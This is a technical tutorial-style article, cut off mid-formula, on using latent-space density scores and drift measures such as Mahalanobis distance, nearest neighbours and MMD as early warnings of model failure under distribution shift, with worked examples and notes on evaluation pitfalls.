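# Latent-space drift and density as early warnings of model failure under distribution shift

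## What would count as a warning before failure?

Latent-space monitoring means watching a trained model's internal numbers for signs that its outputs are going wrong or soon will. Developers fit a model to a finite set of examples, then run it on data that keep changing as cameras age and customers' habits shift. New inputs may produce internal patterns that the training examples never did. If those patterns appear before the errors do, an operator who tracks them could stop a robot or halt a training run in time.

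Late detection can look like early warning. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. On predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the model reached an AUROC of 0.62 (a ranking measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This fell to 0.47 when predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning were excluded, so part of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis early probably came from doctors who had already noticed the condition.

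### Representations and where the training data lie

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, often thousands long. This list is the layer's representation of the input, also called a latent vector or activation. If we treat the numbers as coordinates, each input becomes a point in a latent space. An image classifier produces one point per image at each layer. A language model produces one per token (a word or piece of a word), and the point for the latest token depends on all the text so far. Training tends to put inputs that call for the same answer close together, so photographs of cats form one cloud of points and photographs of trucks another.

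The training data fill very little of this space. Raw images illustrate why, since almost every random setting of the pixels is noise and only a tiny fraction of the possible settings look like a face. The manifold hypothesis is the more general claim that data such as images and text lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, note that researchers still debate the hypothesis, and that several disconnected surfaces may describe image datasets better than a single one. Here, "training manifold" means the part of latent space that the training representations occupy, whatever its shape.

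A sparse region is a part of latent space that contains few training representations, and a density score measures how closely they are packed around a new point. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking datasets, gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime pictures and then used in heavy fog. The foggy pictures land in a sparse region. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an unusual input can also come from a thin part of the training distribution itself. A rare road sign with only a handful of training photographs sits in a sparse region from the first day of use, even without a shift.

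A density score needs only the training representations, whereas a linear probe needs labelled examples. The probe is a simple classifier that computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ from a representation $h$, where $\sigma$ squashes the result to a number between 0 and 1. The weights $w$ and offset $b$ are fitted so that the output is high when the thing of interest is present and low when it is absent. A probe can therefore learn to detect an approaching failure directly if the labelled data includes examples of the run-up to one, but it may miss failures unlike those examples. A density score can react to any novelty that shows up in the representation, but it contains no information about whether that novelty matters.

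### Kinds of change

The training data are pairs of an input $X$ and its correct answer $Y$, drawn from a joint distribution $P(X, Y)$. This distribution equals $P(X)$, how common each input is, times $P(Y \mid X)$, how likely each answer is for that input. It also equals $P(Y)$, how common each answer is, times $P(X \mid Y)$, which describes what the inputs with a given answer look like.

Types of distribution shift are usually named by which distribution changes. In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list everyday causes such as using a vision model at night when it was built on daytime images, a camera starting to blur, or more fog than the designers planned for. In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same, as when flu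 season brings more flu patients but each of them has the usual symptoms. In concept shift (or concept drift), $P(Y \mid X)$ changes and $P(X)$ stays the same, so familiar inputs now have different correct answers, perhaps because an organisation has changed its labelling standards. Real changes often combine all of these.

These differences affect what a monitor that uses only representations can detect. Pure label shift changes the average representation of a batch because the classes appear in new proportions, but it doesn't move more of any class into sparse regions. Under pure concept shift, the inputs keep their distribution, so if the model's weights are also unchanged, the representations keep theirs. No drift measure or density score can then detect the problem, however many answers have become wrong, and only fresh labels will reveal it.

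None of these names says whether the model suffers. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that the line that matters for alarms runs between harmful and benign shifts. Let $R_S(f)$ be the risk of model $f$ (its expected loss, for instance its error rate) on data like the training data, and $R_T(f)$ its risk on the new data. They treat a shift as harmful when

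$$R_T(f) > R_S(f) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the operator picks beforehand. Plenty of shifts fall short of this. If a classifier has learned a boundary that still separates the classes where the new inputs lie, the inputs can move a long way at no cost, and an alarm only causes delay and expense.

All of this assumes a fixed model, so any movement of the representations is input drift. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, produces model drift, in which the weights change and identical inputs get new representations. Measuring model drift requires keeping the inputs fixed, because otherwise the movement could come from either the inputs or the model. For example, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) runs the same 115 neutral prompts through every saved version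 of a model and tracks how the average activation moves. Developers want some model drift, since training that moved no representations would have taught the model very little.

### Four clocks

To say that one thing came before another we need something to count.

In a data stream, the unit is the batch, such as a day's transactions or a month's scans. Onset is the first batch in which the error rate exceeds the tolerance, so an early warning has to come in an earlier batch. Correct labels often arrive late, which can make an alarm look earlier than it is. A bank may learn only a year later which loans went bad, so a drift alarm in the month when accuracy fell will arrive long before anyone can measure the fall. That alarm is useful, but it counts as concurrent detection because it came in the same batch as the failure.

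For a robot, the unit is a step within a task. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) aim to flag, as early and accurately as possible, situations from which the robot's policy (the model that chooses its actions) would not complete the task. The start of a failure can be hard to place. It is clear when a robot drops a cup, but the bad grip that made the drop inevitable may have come fifty steps earlier. Researchers who record only whether the attempt succeeded have to measure lead time back from the end of the attempt, so an alarm raised well after the bad grip can look early.

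For generated text, *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) defines the onset of a failure as its first token, such as the token where a response starts repeating in a loop.

In a training run, the unit of time is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and onset is the first checkpoint whose behaviour crosses some limit in a test. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, express position in a run as a fraction of its planned budget, which would also make lead times comparable between short and long runs. The spacing of checkpoints limits how short a lead can be detected. For example, if checkpoints are saved every ten training steps, a lead of three steps will be missed.

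When a model classifies a single image, the prediction and the density score come from the same pass through the network, so the score can at best flag an error as it happens rather than forecast it. This may still be very useful, because a system can withhold the answer or refer the case to a person.

With the clocks in place, three tasks come apart. OOD detection tries to tell whether an input comes from a different distribution from the training data. Error detection tries to tell whether the model's answer is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make the gap precise by defining a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

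$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

with $\Omega(x)$ the true answer. This set depends on the particular model $f$. Replace the network with a better one and a perfect error detector would have to behave differently, while a perfect OOD detector would not, because its target depends only on the task and the training data. The two disagree whenever a model copes with an unfamiliar input or fails on an ordinary one. (They do coincide in part when an input belongs to a class that the model has no label for, since the model cannot then be right.) Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, keep the same separation in a framework for aircraft landing, where they treat OOD status as a rough proxy for error at best.

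An early warning must also come before the failure. When a car drives into a fog bank, a perfect OOD detector fires at the first foggy frame, while a perfect error detector fires on exactly those frames where the vision system misses something. A perfect early-warning monitor fires some frames before the first miss and stays silent in fog that the system handles well. Many papers obscure this difference by using "failure detection" to mean either spotting wrong predictions one at a time or raising an alarm once a failure is under way.

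### What an early-warning claim needs

The requirements below are based mostly on work by De Negri and colleagues and on Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which is about monitors for language-model agents.

- A dated onset, which somebody determines without looking at the monitor's output. The convention matters, because a later onset makes every alarm look earlier.
- A threshold fixed in advance. The operator chooses it on separate validation data, at an error rate that the application can bear, and leaves it alone during the test. A threshold picked after seeing the test results shows only what the monitor could have done with hindsight.
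- A lead time, in the units of the relevant clock, together with the share of failures that triggered no alarm. A long median lead means little if it describes the third of failures that the monitor caught.
- A false-alarm rate on cases that did not fail.
- A comparison with cheap signals available at the same moment, above all the model's own confidence in its answer, but also the length of the text or the time elapsed.

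Even a monitor that fires at random will sometimes fire before the onset of failure, and it will do so more often when failures tend to start late. De Negri and colleagues therefore compare each monitor with random alarms set to the same false-alarm budget.

Gao gives a formal reason for including low-compute signals on the list. Activations are a fixed function of the model's input, so they add no information about the outcome for anyone who has the complete input and unlimited ability to analyse it. But they can offer the same information in a form that a small, fast monitor can use. The case for watching latent space therefore always depends on a comparison with the alternatives, and a good score alone is not enough.

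### Reading the numbers

AUROC is the most common figure in this literature. Take one random case that failed and one that did not, with scores $S^+$ and $S^-$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

The AUROC formula includes neither a threshold nor the time at which the score rises. For example, a monitor's score might jump only after a robot drops its cup, and stay flat otherwise. If we rate each attempt by its highest score, every failed attempt ranks above every successful one. The AUROC is then a perfect 1, even though the monitor gave no warning before the drop.

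The false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free cases in which the monitor raises an alarm, so it depends on what counts as a case. In Gao's example, a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per check. Over ten independent checks in one task, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, about 40%, and over twenty it is 64%. Real checks are rarely independent, so the chance for ten checks could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Gao also calculates that an operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% needs at least 59 independent failure-free cases just to set a threshold. In an endless stream, even a tiny rate per batch eventually produces a false alarm, so Podkopaev and Ramdas instead bound the probability of ever raising one.

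Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the monitor flags and the share of successes that it doesn't flag. It is useful when failures are rare, because a monitor that never flags anything would still score high on ordinary accuracy.

An operator can't tell from either measure how far to trust an alarm. Suppose 20 of 1,000 episodes fail, and a monitor warns before the onset of 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the successful episodes. It would then raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of its alarms would precede a failure.

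| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode fails | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Episode succeeds | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 alarms, 18 (27%) are correct. Balanced accuracy still looks good at 92.5%. Plain accuracy is 94.9%, lower than the 98% a monitor would get by never firing.

The 27% depends heavily on how common failure is. If 200 episodes in 1,000 failed, the same monitor would give 180 true alarms and 40 false ones, so 82% of its alarms would be right. If only 2 failed, about 3 or 4 alarms in 100 would be right. To make half the alarms right at the original failure rate, the developers would have to cut false alarms from 5% of successes to about 1.8% while still catching the same 18 failures. Whether they need to depends on how much harm false alarms do. 49 needless one-second pauses would barely slow a warehouse robot, but needlessly abandoning 49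 training runs could do far more harm than the failures.

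## How are drift and density in a representation measured?

To set up a monitor, developers run the fixed model over a reference set, usually its training data, and save one layer's representation of each input. They then compare new representations with the saved ones. A density score does this for one input at a time, while a drift measure compares two batches.

### Distance to the nearest class

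For classifiers, the standard density score is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues proposed for this use in 2018. It models each class as an oval cloud of points and assumes that all the clouds have the same shape and size. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, lay out the calculation, with $\phi(x)$ for the representation of input $x$:

1. For each class $c$, average the representations of its training examples to get a mean $\mu_c$.
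2. Subtract from every training representation the mean of its own class, and pool what remains into one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This matrix records how far representations stray from their class mean, and in which directions.
3. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class, $d_c(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$, and keep the smallest.
4. Raise an alarm if that smallest distance exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually choose the threshold that lets 95% of familiar inputs through.

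Take a class with mean (0, 0) whose representations have variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, with no correlation between the axes. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie two units from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

$$\frac{2^2}{4} + \frac{0^2}{0.25} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0^2}{4} + \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 16.$$

The first point is one standard deviation out and the second is four. If the cloud is Gaussian, about 61% of the class's members lie at least as far out as the first point, but only about 1 in 3,000 lie as far out as the second.

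The same sum works in any number of dimensions. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write it as $\sum_i y_i^2 / \lambda_i$, where $y_i$ is the offset along the $i$-th principal direction of the training data and $\lambda_i$ is the variance in that direction. A small offset in a direction where the training data hardly vary can therefore add more to the sum than a large offset in a direction where they vary widely. They tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), with pictures of house numbers as the OOD inputs. The nine directions with the most variance, out of 512, were enough to classify the photographs with 94.1% accuracy, as good as using all 512. The other 503 gave only 20.5%. But those 503 directions were better for OOD detection, with an AUROC of 0.94, matching the full distance, compared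 with 0.88 for the top nine. A single Gaussian fitted to all the data without class labels also reached 0.94. In this test, the distance detected OOD inputs mainly by using information that the classifier barely needs.

Ren and colleagues proposed a relative version in 2021. It subtracts the distance from the centre of all the training data pooled together:

$$d_c^{\text{rel}}(x) = d_c(x) - (\phi(x) - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_0),$$

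where $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ ignore the classes. To see what this changes, add a second class to the example, equally common and equally spread, with its mean at (8, 0). The pooled data then have mean (4, 0) and variances 20 and 0.25.

| Point | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to pooled data | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the centre of a class | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
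| (0, 2), off to the side of that class | 16 | 16.8 | −0.8 |
| (4, 0), midway between the classes | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The plain distance ranks (0, 2) as the strangest point, while the relative distance ranks the midpoint as strangest. The relative distance gives (0, 2) the same score as the centre of a class, because the subtraction cancels the axis along which both classes vary in the same way. Which ranking is more useful depends on where the OOD inputs fall.

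Published comparisons mostly report the share of OOD inputs that raise no alarm when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through. We call this the miss rate; papers call it FPR95, because they count "familiar" as the positive answer. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compared the two distances across many vision models, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data. The relative version did better in most settings and helped most on models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. On twelve models trained on ImageNet, both versions averaged a miss rate of 37.2%.

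### Neighbours, mixtures and kernels

The nearest-neighbour score drops both the class labels and the oval clouds. It measures the distance from a new representation $z$ to every saved one and keeps the $k$-th smallest, $r_k(z)$. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, give the density estimate that goes with it:

$$\hat{p}(z) = \frac{k-1}{N \, V(r_k(z))},$$

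where $N$ is the number of saved representations and $V(r)$ is the volume of a ball of radius $r$. If the ball has to grow a long way before it takes in $k$ neighbours, the region is sparse. In $m$ dimensions the volume grows as $r^m$, so doubling the distance divides the estimate by 4 in two dimensions and by $2^m$ in general. The distance and the density estimate still rank inputs identically, so monitors can use $r_k$ directly and skip the volume. A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to stray training points, but it may also make a small genuine cluster look sparse.

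A Gaussian mixture is a compromise between these approaches. It describes the training representations as a weighted sum of oval clouds,

$$p(z) = \sum_j \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_j, \Sigma_j),$$

and the fitting procedure finds the clouds itself, so it also works for models that predict a number and have no classes. Dua, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection*, fit a mixture and then take the smallest Mahalanobis distance to any cloud, using each cloud's own covariance. (This isn't quite a density, since it leaves out a term for the cloud's size, and a very wide cloud will make almost everything look close.) Results depended on the number of clouds, so they averaged the score over several choices. They tried it on hand X-rays with altered brightness, using a model that predicts the patient's sex. The averaged score reached an AUROC of 0.82,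 level with the class-based Mahalanobis distance and well above the 0.68 from the model's own top probability. Most of that came from drastic changes. Doubling the brightness gave 0.81, while cutting it by a fifth gave 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

Kernel density estimation goes further and places a small bump on every saved representation:

$$\hat{p}(z) = \frac{1}{N h^m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{z - z_i}{h}\right).$$

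$K$ is the shape of the bump, often a Gaussian, and $h$ is its width. If $h$ is too small, familiar inputs that fall between the bumps get a low density estimate, and if it is too large, the estimate smooths over real gaps in the data.

Developers can also train a second network to learn the density. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on an image classifier's representations. Some robot monitors use random network distillation, which scores how badly one small network imitates another on the new input, without estimating density.

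### Comparing whole batches

To catch changes that density scores can miss, such as label shift, a monitor compares a current window of representations with a reference window.

The simplest measure is the distance between the two means, $\|\mu - \mu'\|$. The Fréchet distance also compares the spread. It fits a Gaussian to each window and computes

$$F = \|\mu - \mu'\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma + \Sigma' - 2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\right),$$

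which in one dimension is just $(\mu - \mu')^2 + (\sigma - \sigma')^2$.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) fits nothing. It uses a kernel $k(a, b)$, a similarity that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and compares average similarity within the windows to average similarity across them:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(z_1, z_2) + \mathbb{E}\,k(z'_1, z'_2) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z, z').$$

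Here $z$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are random draws from the reference distribution, and the primed letters are draws from the current one. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

Suppose one coordinate of the reference representations is −1 for half the inputs and +1 for the other half, because the model has learned two classes. The MMD column uses the kernel $e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$.

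| Current window | Distance between means | Fréchet distance | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at −1, half at +1 (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half at 0, half at 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Half at −3, half at +3 | 0 | 4 | 0.93 |
| 75% at 0, 12.5% at −2, 12.5% at +2 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

When the classes spread out to −3 and +3, every input has moved by two units, but the moves cancel, so a test on the mean detects no change. In the last window, three quarters of the inputs sit in the gap between the classes, where there were no training examples. The mean and variance are unchanged, so the test on the mean again detects nothing and the Fréchet distance is zero. MMD detects the change, but it would register much less of it with a very wide kernel, which responds almost only to differences in the mean.

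None of these measures will be exactly zero for two real samples, even if the source hasn't changed. In that case, the average squared distance between the means of two windows of $n$ inputs is $2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/n$. With 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and windows of 100 inputs, that comes to 20. A true shift of one unit in the mean would raise it only to 21, an increase that is easy to miss amid the sampling noise.

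The threshold therefore has to come from the reference data. One way is to draw many pairs of windows, each the same size as the live windows, from familiar data that the model didn't train on, and compute the measure for every pair. The value that only 1% of the pairs exceed becomes the threshold. On daily batches this would still cause three or four false alarms a year. If the live inputs come in runs of similar items, such as consecutive video frames, the reference windows should be made of runs too, because randomly mixed windows differ less from one another than real ones do.

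A classifier can also replace a fixed formula. *Discovering Distribution Shifts using Latent Space Representations* (Betthauser et al., 2022) describes a test that takes many subsamples from two datasets, computes features of each, and classifies them as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. This test and another proposed in the paper detected shifts that affected models, in both synthetic and real data.

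The choice of reference window matters as much as the formula. Suppose the mean moves 0.05 units a week in a steady direction and the threshold is 0.5. A monitor that compares each week with the week before will never fire. One that keeps its original reference will fire after about ten weeks, but if that reference holds only summer data, it may also fire every winter. (Researchers compare two versions of a model with other measures, such as CKA.)

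### Dimension, sample size and layer

Nearest-neighbour scores rely on some points being much nearer than others, and this becomes less true as dimensions are added. Ghosal and colleagues imagine 50,000 points scattered evenly in a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube containing ten of them needs sides of about 0.9958, because $0.9958^{2048} \approx 10/50{,}000$, so the "neighbourhood" spans nearly the full range of every dimension. In two dimensions, the sides would only need to be about 0.014.

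Real representations concentrate on the training manifold, so the example overstates the problem. When Ghosal and colleagues used CIFAR-100 (the 100-class sibling of CIFAR-10) as the familiar data, the ordinary nearest-neighbour score had a miss rate of 47%, which is poor but still useful. They reduced it to 31% by training the network to base each class on a small subset of its coordinates, but someone who only wants to monitor a model often can't retrain it. They found that using too few coordinates made detection worse because some useful information was lost.

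The Mahalanobis distance has a different problem in high dimensions, because it requires a covariance matrix that contains 295,296 separate numbers for 768 coordinates. With too few training examples, the matrix has no inverse and the distance can't be computed. Even with enough examples to invert it, sampling error tends to make the smallest variances too small, and these affect the sum most. In the two-dimensional example, if a small sample gave a second variance of 0.125 instead of 0.25, the score of (0, 2) would double from 16 to 32.

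A common repair, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, pulls all the variances towards their average:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1 - \gamma)\,\Sigma + \gamma\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{m}\, I.$$

A formula sets $\gamma$ from the training data alone. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the variances of 4 and 0.25 become 3.81 and 0.44, and the score of (0, 2) falls from 16 to about 9. *MM++* (Hossain, Islam Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of shrinkage on a version of ImageNet in which many classes have few examples. When the task was to distinguish these images from corrupted ones, shrinkage raised the AUROC of the paper's method from 0.76 to 0.84. Uneven class sizes hurt the nearest-neighbour score more. It averaged 0.53 over six OOD datasets, compared with 0.77 for the plain Mahalanobis distance on the same model. This is probably because the $k$-th neighbour of any image in a class with fewer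 than $k$ training examples must belong to another class.

The measurements also depend on which layer the representation comes from. Early layers of a vision network mostly respond to edges and textures, while later ones group each class into a tight cluster. A blurred photograph may look unusual in a middle layer but ordinary by the final layers. Most recent work uses the penultimate layer, the last before the class scores, partly by convention.

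MM++ adds an intermediate layer, which it selects by how sharply the representations get compressed there. For layer $l$ with $D_l$ coordinates, let $\bar\lambda_i$ be the share of the within-class variance that lies along direction $i$. Hossain and colleagues compute

$$\rho_l = -\frac{1}{D_l} \sum_i \bar\lambda_i \ln \bar\lambda_i,$$

which is high when the variance is spread over many directions, and pick the layer with the largest drop in $\rho$ from the layer before. They join its representation to the penultimate one and compute a single Mahalanobis distance on the longer vector. This can expose an input that looks normal at each layer separately but combines them in a way that no training example did. On the corrupted images, joining the layers without shrinkage barely helped (0.76, against 0.75 for the penultimate layer alone), because a longer vector makes the covariance harder to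 estimate. Nor did more layers always help: performance dropped when they went from two to three.

*EOOD* (2025) instead picks the network block that responds most differently to training images and artificial OOD images, so the choice is only as good as the artificial images. No rule for picking a layer seems likely to suit every kind of shift, and a threshold set at one layer can't be used at another.

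### Feature norms, Mahalanobis++ and MahaVar

Müller and Hein investigated why the Mahalanobis distance worked worse with a strong image classifier, SwinV2-B, than with a slightly less accurate model. On NINCO, a set of photographs checked to exclude ImageNet's classes, the miss rate was 58% for SwinV2-B and 31% for the other model. Müller and Hein traced the difference to feature norms, the lengths of the representation vectors.

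Vectors drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian vary very little in length. In 1,024 dimensions, for example, vectors from a standard Gaussian have lengths of about 32, give or take 0.7. The lengths of SwinV2-B's representations varied much more than its fitted Gaussians predicted, both within and between classes, so the Mahalanobis distance partly measured length. Short vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not, and OOD inputs with short vectors therefore passed as normal. Some of these inputs should have been easy to detect, such as plain black or single-colour images, which produce weak activations. SwinV2 failed ten of 17 simple synthetic tests of this sort, where a miss rate of at least 10% counted as a failure.

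Mahalanobis++ divides every representation by its length, $\hat\phi(x) = \phi(x)/\|\phi(x)\|$, both before fitting the means and covariance and when scoring new inputs. With this change, SwinV2 failed none of the 17 tests, and its miss rate on NINCO fell from 58% to 31%. Over 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. One model's miss rate dropped from 95.5% to 44.5%, and without that model the mean improvement would be about 6.6 points instead of 7.6. Three models got slightly worse, and the norms of two of them were already close to the values expected under a Gaussian.

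Janiak and colleagues found a smaller benefit on their twelve models, from 37.2% to 36.0%. They varied the strength of normalisation by dividing the vector $\phi(x)$ by $\|\phi(x)\|^\beta$, where $\beta = 0$ leaves it unchanged and $\beta = 1$ gives Mahalanobis++. The best $\beta$ differed widely between models and OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. Choosing $\beta$ for each model from the shape of its familiar data brought the average to 35.3%.

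MahaVar, by Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, keeps the normalisation and adds information from the other classes. A familiar input tends to be close to one class and far from all the rest, while an OOD input is more often at a middling distance from everything. The score is

$$S(x) = -\min_c d_c(x) + \alpha \operatorname{Var}_c[d_c(x)],$$

where a higher value means more familiar. Imagine four classes and two inputs, one at squared distances 12, 40, 40 and 40, the other at 12, 20, 20 and 20. The nearest-class distance can't separate them. But their variances are 147 and 12, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ the scores are −4.65 and −11.4, and the second input looks more suspicious.

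The results below all use ImageNet as the familiar data and the same five OOD datasets.

| Change | Models | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalise length (Müller and Hein) | 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Normalise length (Janiak and colleagues) | 12 | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Normalise length (Kim and Yoon) | 3 | 62.9% | 47.4% |
| Then add the variance term (Kim and Yoon) | 3 | 47.4% | 44.7% |

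Adding the variance term raised Kim and Yoon's average AUROC from 0.878 to 0.886. This modest gain requires choosing $\alpha$ on validation data that include OOD images, which an operator may not have. The variance alone was a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.60. The term also helped less on the one model with fewer coordinates than classes (768 against 1,000). The theory behind the method assumes that the class means are all equally far apart, which is impossible with so few coordinates.

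The rows differ largely because they use different models, so a miss rate measured on one network is a poor guide to the miss rate on another. Even the lowest miss rate averaged over three models is almost 45% of the OOD images, with false alarms on 5% of the familiar ones.

### Entropy in intermediate layers

Another kind of score looks at how much a representation wobbles when part of the network is switched off at random. Arnez, Radermacher and Terrier (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Neural Network Latent Space Uncertainty*, tried this on a driving model that labels every pixel of a camera image. They ran part of the network 32 times on each image, blanking out different patches of an internal layer each time, and so got 32 slightly different latent vectors. From these they estimated the entropy,

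$$H(z \mid x) = -\int p(z \mid x) \log p(z \mid x)\, dz,$$

which is high when the vectors scatter widely and low when they agree.

Some OOD images had higher entropy than normal images, but others had unusually low entropy, which would usually suggest low uncertainty. A single cut-off for high entropy would have missed these. The study therefore used kernel density estimation to fit one curve to the entropy values of normal images and another to those of images from a dirty lens, then assigned each new image to the likelier group. On 120 test images, this gave an AUROC of 0.86 with one entropy value for the whole vector and 0.95 with a separate value for each coordinate, compared with 0.77 for the Mahalanobis distance.

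That test was small, and the monitor had seen 140 dirty-lens images in training, so in what it needs it was closer to a linear probe than to a density score. A later version, by Arnez, Montoya Vasquez and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Representation Entropy Density for Distribution Shift Detection*, extends the idea to image classification and object detection. It performed about as well as the leading alternatives and took less computation than other methods that estimate a network's uncertainty by sampling. (In MM++, "entropy density" means something else: the quantity $\rho_l$, which describes a whole layer and says nothing about any single input.)

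## Why should unfamiliar representations go with errors, and when do they not?

Training fits a model to its training examples. Where examples are few, many functions fit them equally well, so the model may learn one that differs from the true function. We should therefore expect more errors where the training data are sparser.

A small calculation shows what this argument assumes. Suppose a model predicts a number from a representation, and neither the prediction nor the true value changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance in latent space. If the prediction is off by $e$ at the nearest training example, which lies at distance $r$, then at the new point it is off by at most

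$$e + 2Lr,$$

because the prediction can have moved by $Lr$ one way and the true value by $Lr$ the other way. With $e = 0.1$ and $L = 0.5$, the limit is 0.2 at a distance of 0.1 and 2.1 at a distance of 2. The actual error at a distance of 2 could still be zero. And the limit no longer holds if the true values have changed since training, or if the network gives the same representation to inputs with different true values.

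In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) use epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, to argue that unfamiliar representations go with errors. Epistemic uncertainty is high at an input unlike anything in the training set and falls once that input is added. Latent-space density changes in the opposite direction, so it is a natural proxy. When they trained a network on increasingly large portions of a handwritten-digit dataset, density rose while the entropy of the network's class probabilities stayed about the same.

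But lack of data is only one source of error. The set included ambiguous digits whose densities overlapped with those of clear digits, so a density score gives little warning of a model's mistakes on them.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a similar limit for whole datasets. Their theorem covers a classifier $h$ that gives one of two answers and belongs to a set $\mathcal{H}$ of possible classifiers. For a latent-space monitor, $\mathcal{H}$ could be every linear classifier on one layer's representations. With $S$ for data like the training data and $T$ for the new data,

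$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S, T) + \lambda.$$

- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the classifier's error rates on the old and new data.
- $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h_1, h_2 \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \Pr_S[h_1 \ne h_2] - \Pr_T[h_1 \ne h_2] \right|$ is the divergence. Take two classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$, measure how often they disagree on each dataset, and find the pair for which the two rates differ most. This needs no labels.
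- $\lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right]$ is the combined error of the one classifier that does best on both datasets together.

The proof compares $h$ with that best joint classifier, $h^*$. On the new data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the old data by at most half the divergence. On the old data, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Combining these bounds gives the theorem.

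An operator without new labels can't measure $\lambda$, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists a non-estimable term of this kind as a standard part of such bounds. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that $\lambda$ is zero if one labelling rule is correct for both datasets and $\mathcal{H}$ contains that rule. Someone who treats low divergence as a sign of safety is assuming that $\lambda$ is small.

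The divergence itself has to come from samples, and this adds another term. For $m$ unlabelled inputs from each dataset, Ben-David and colleagues add

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d \log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

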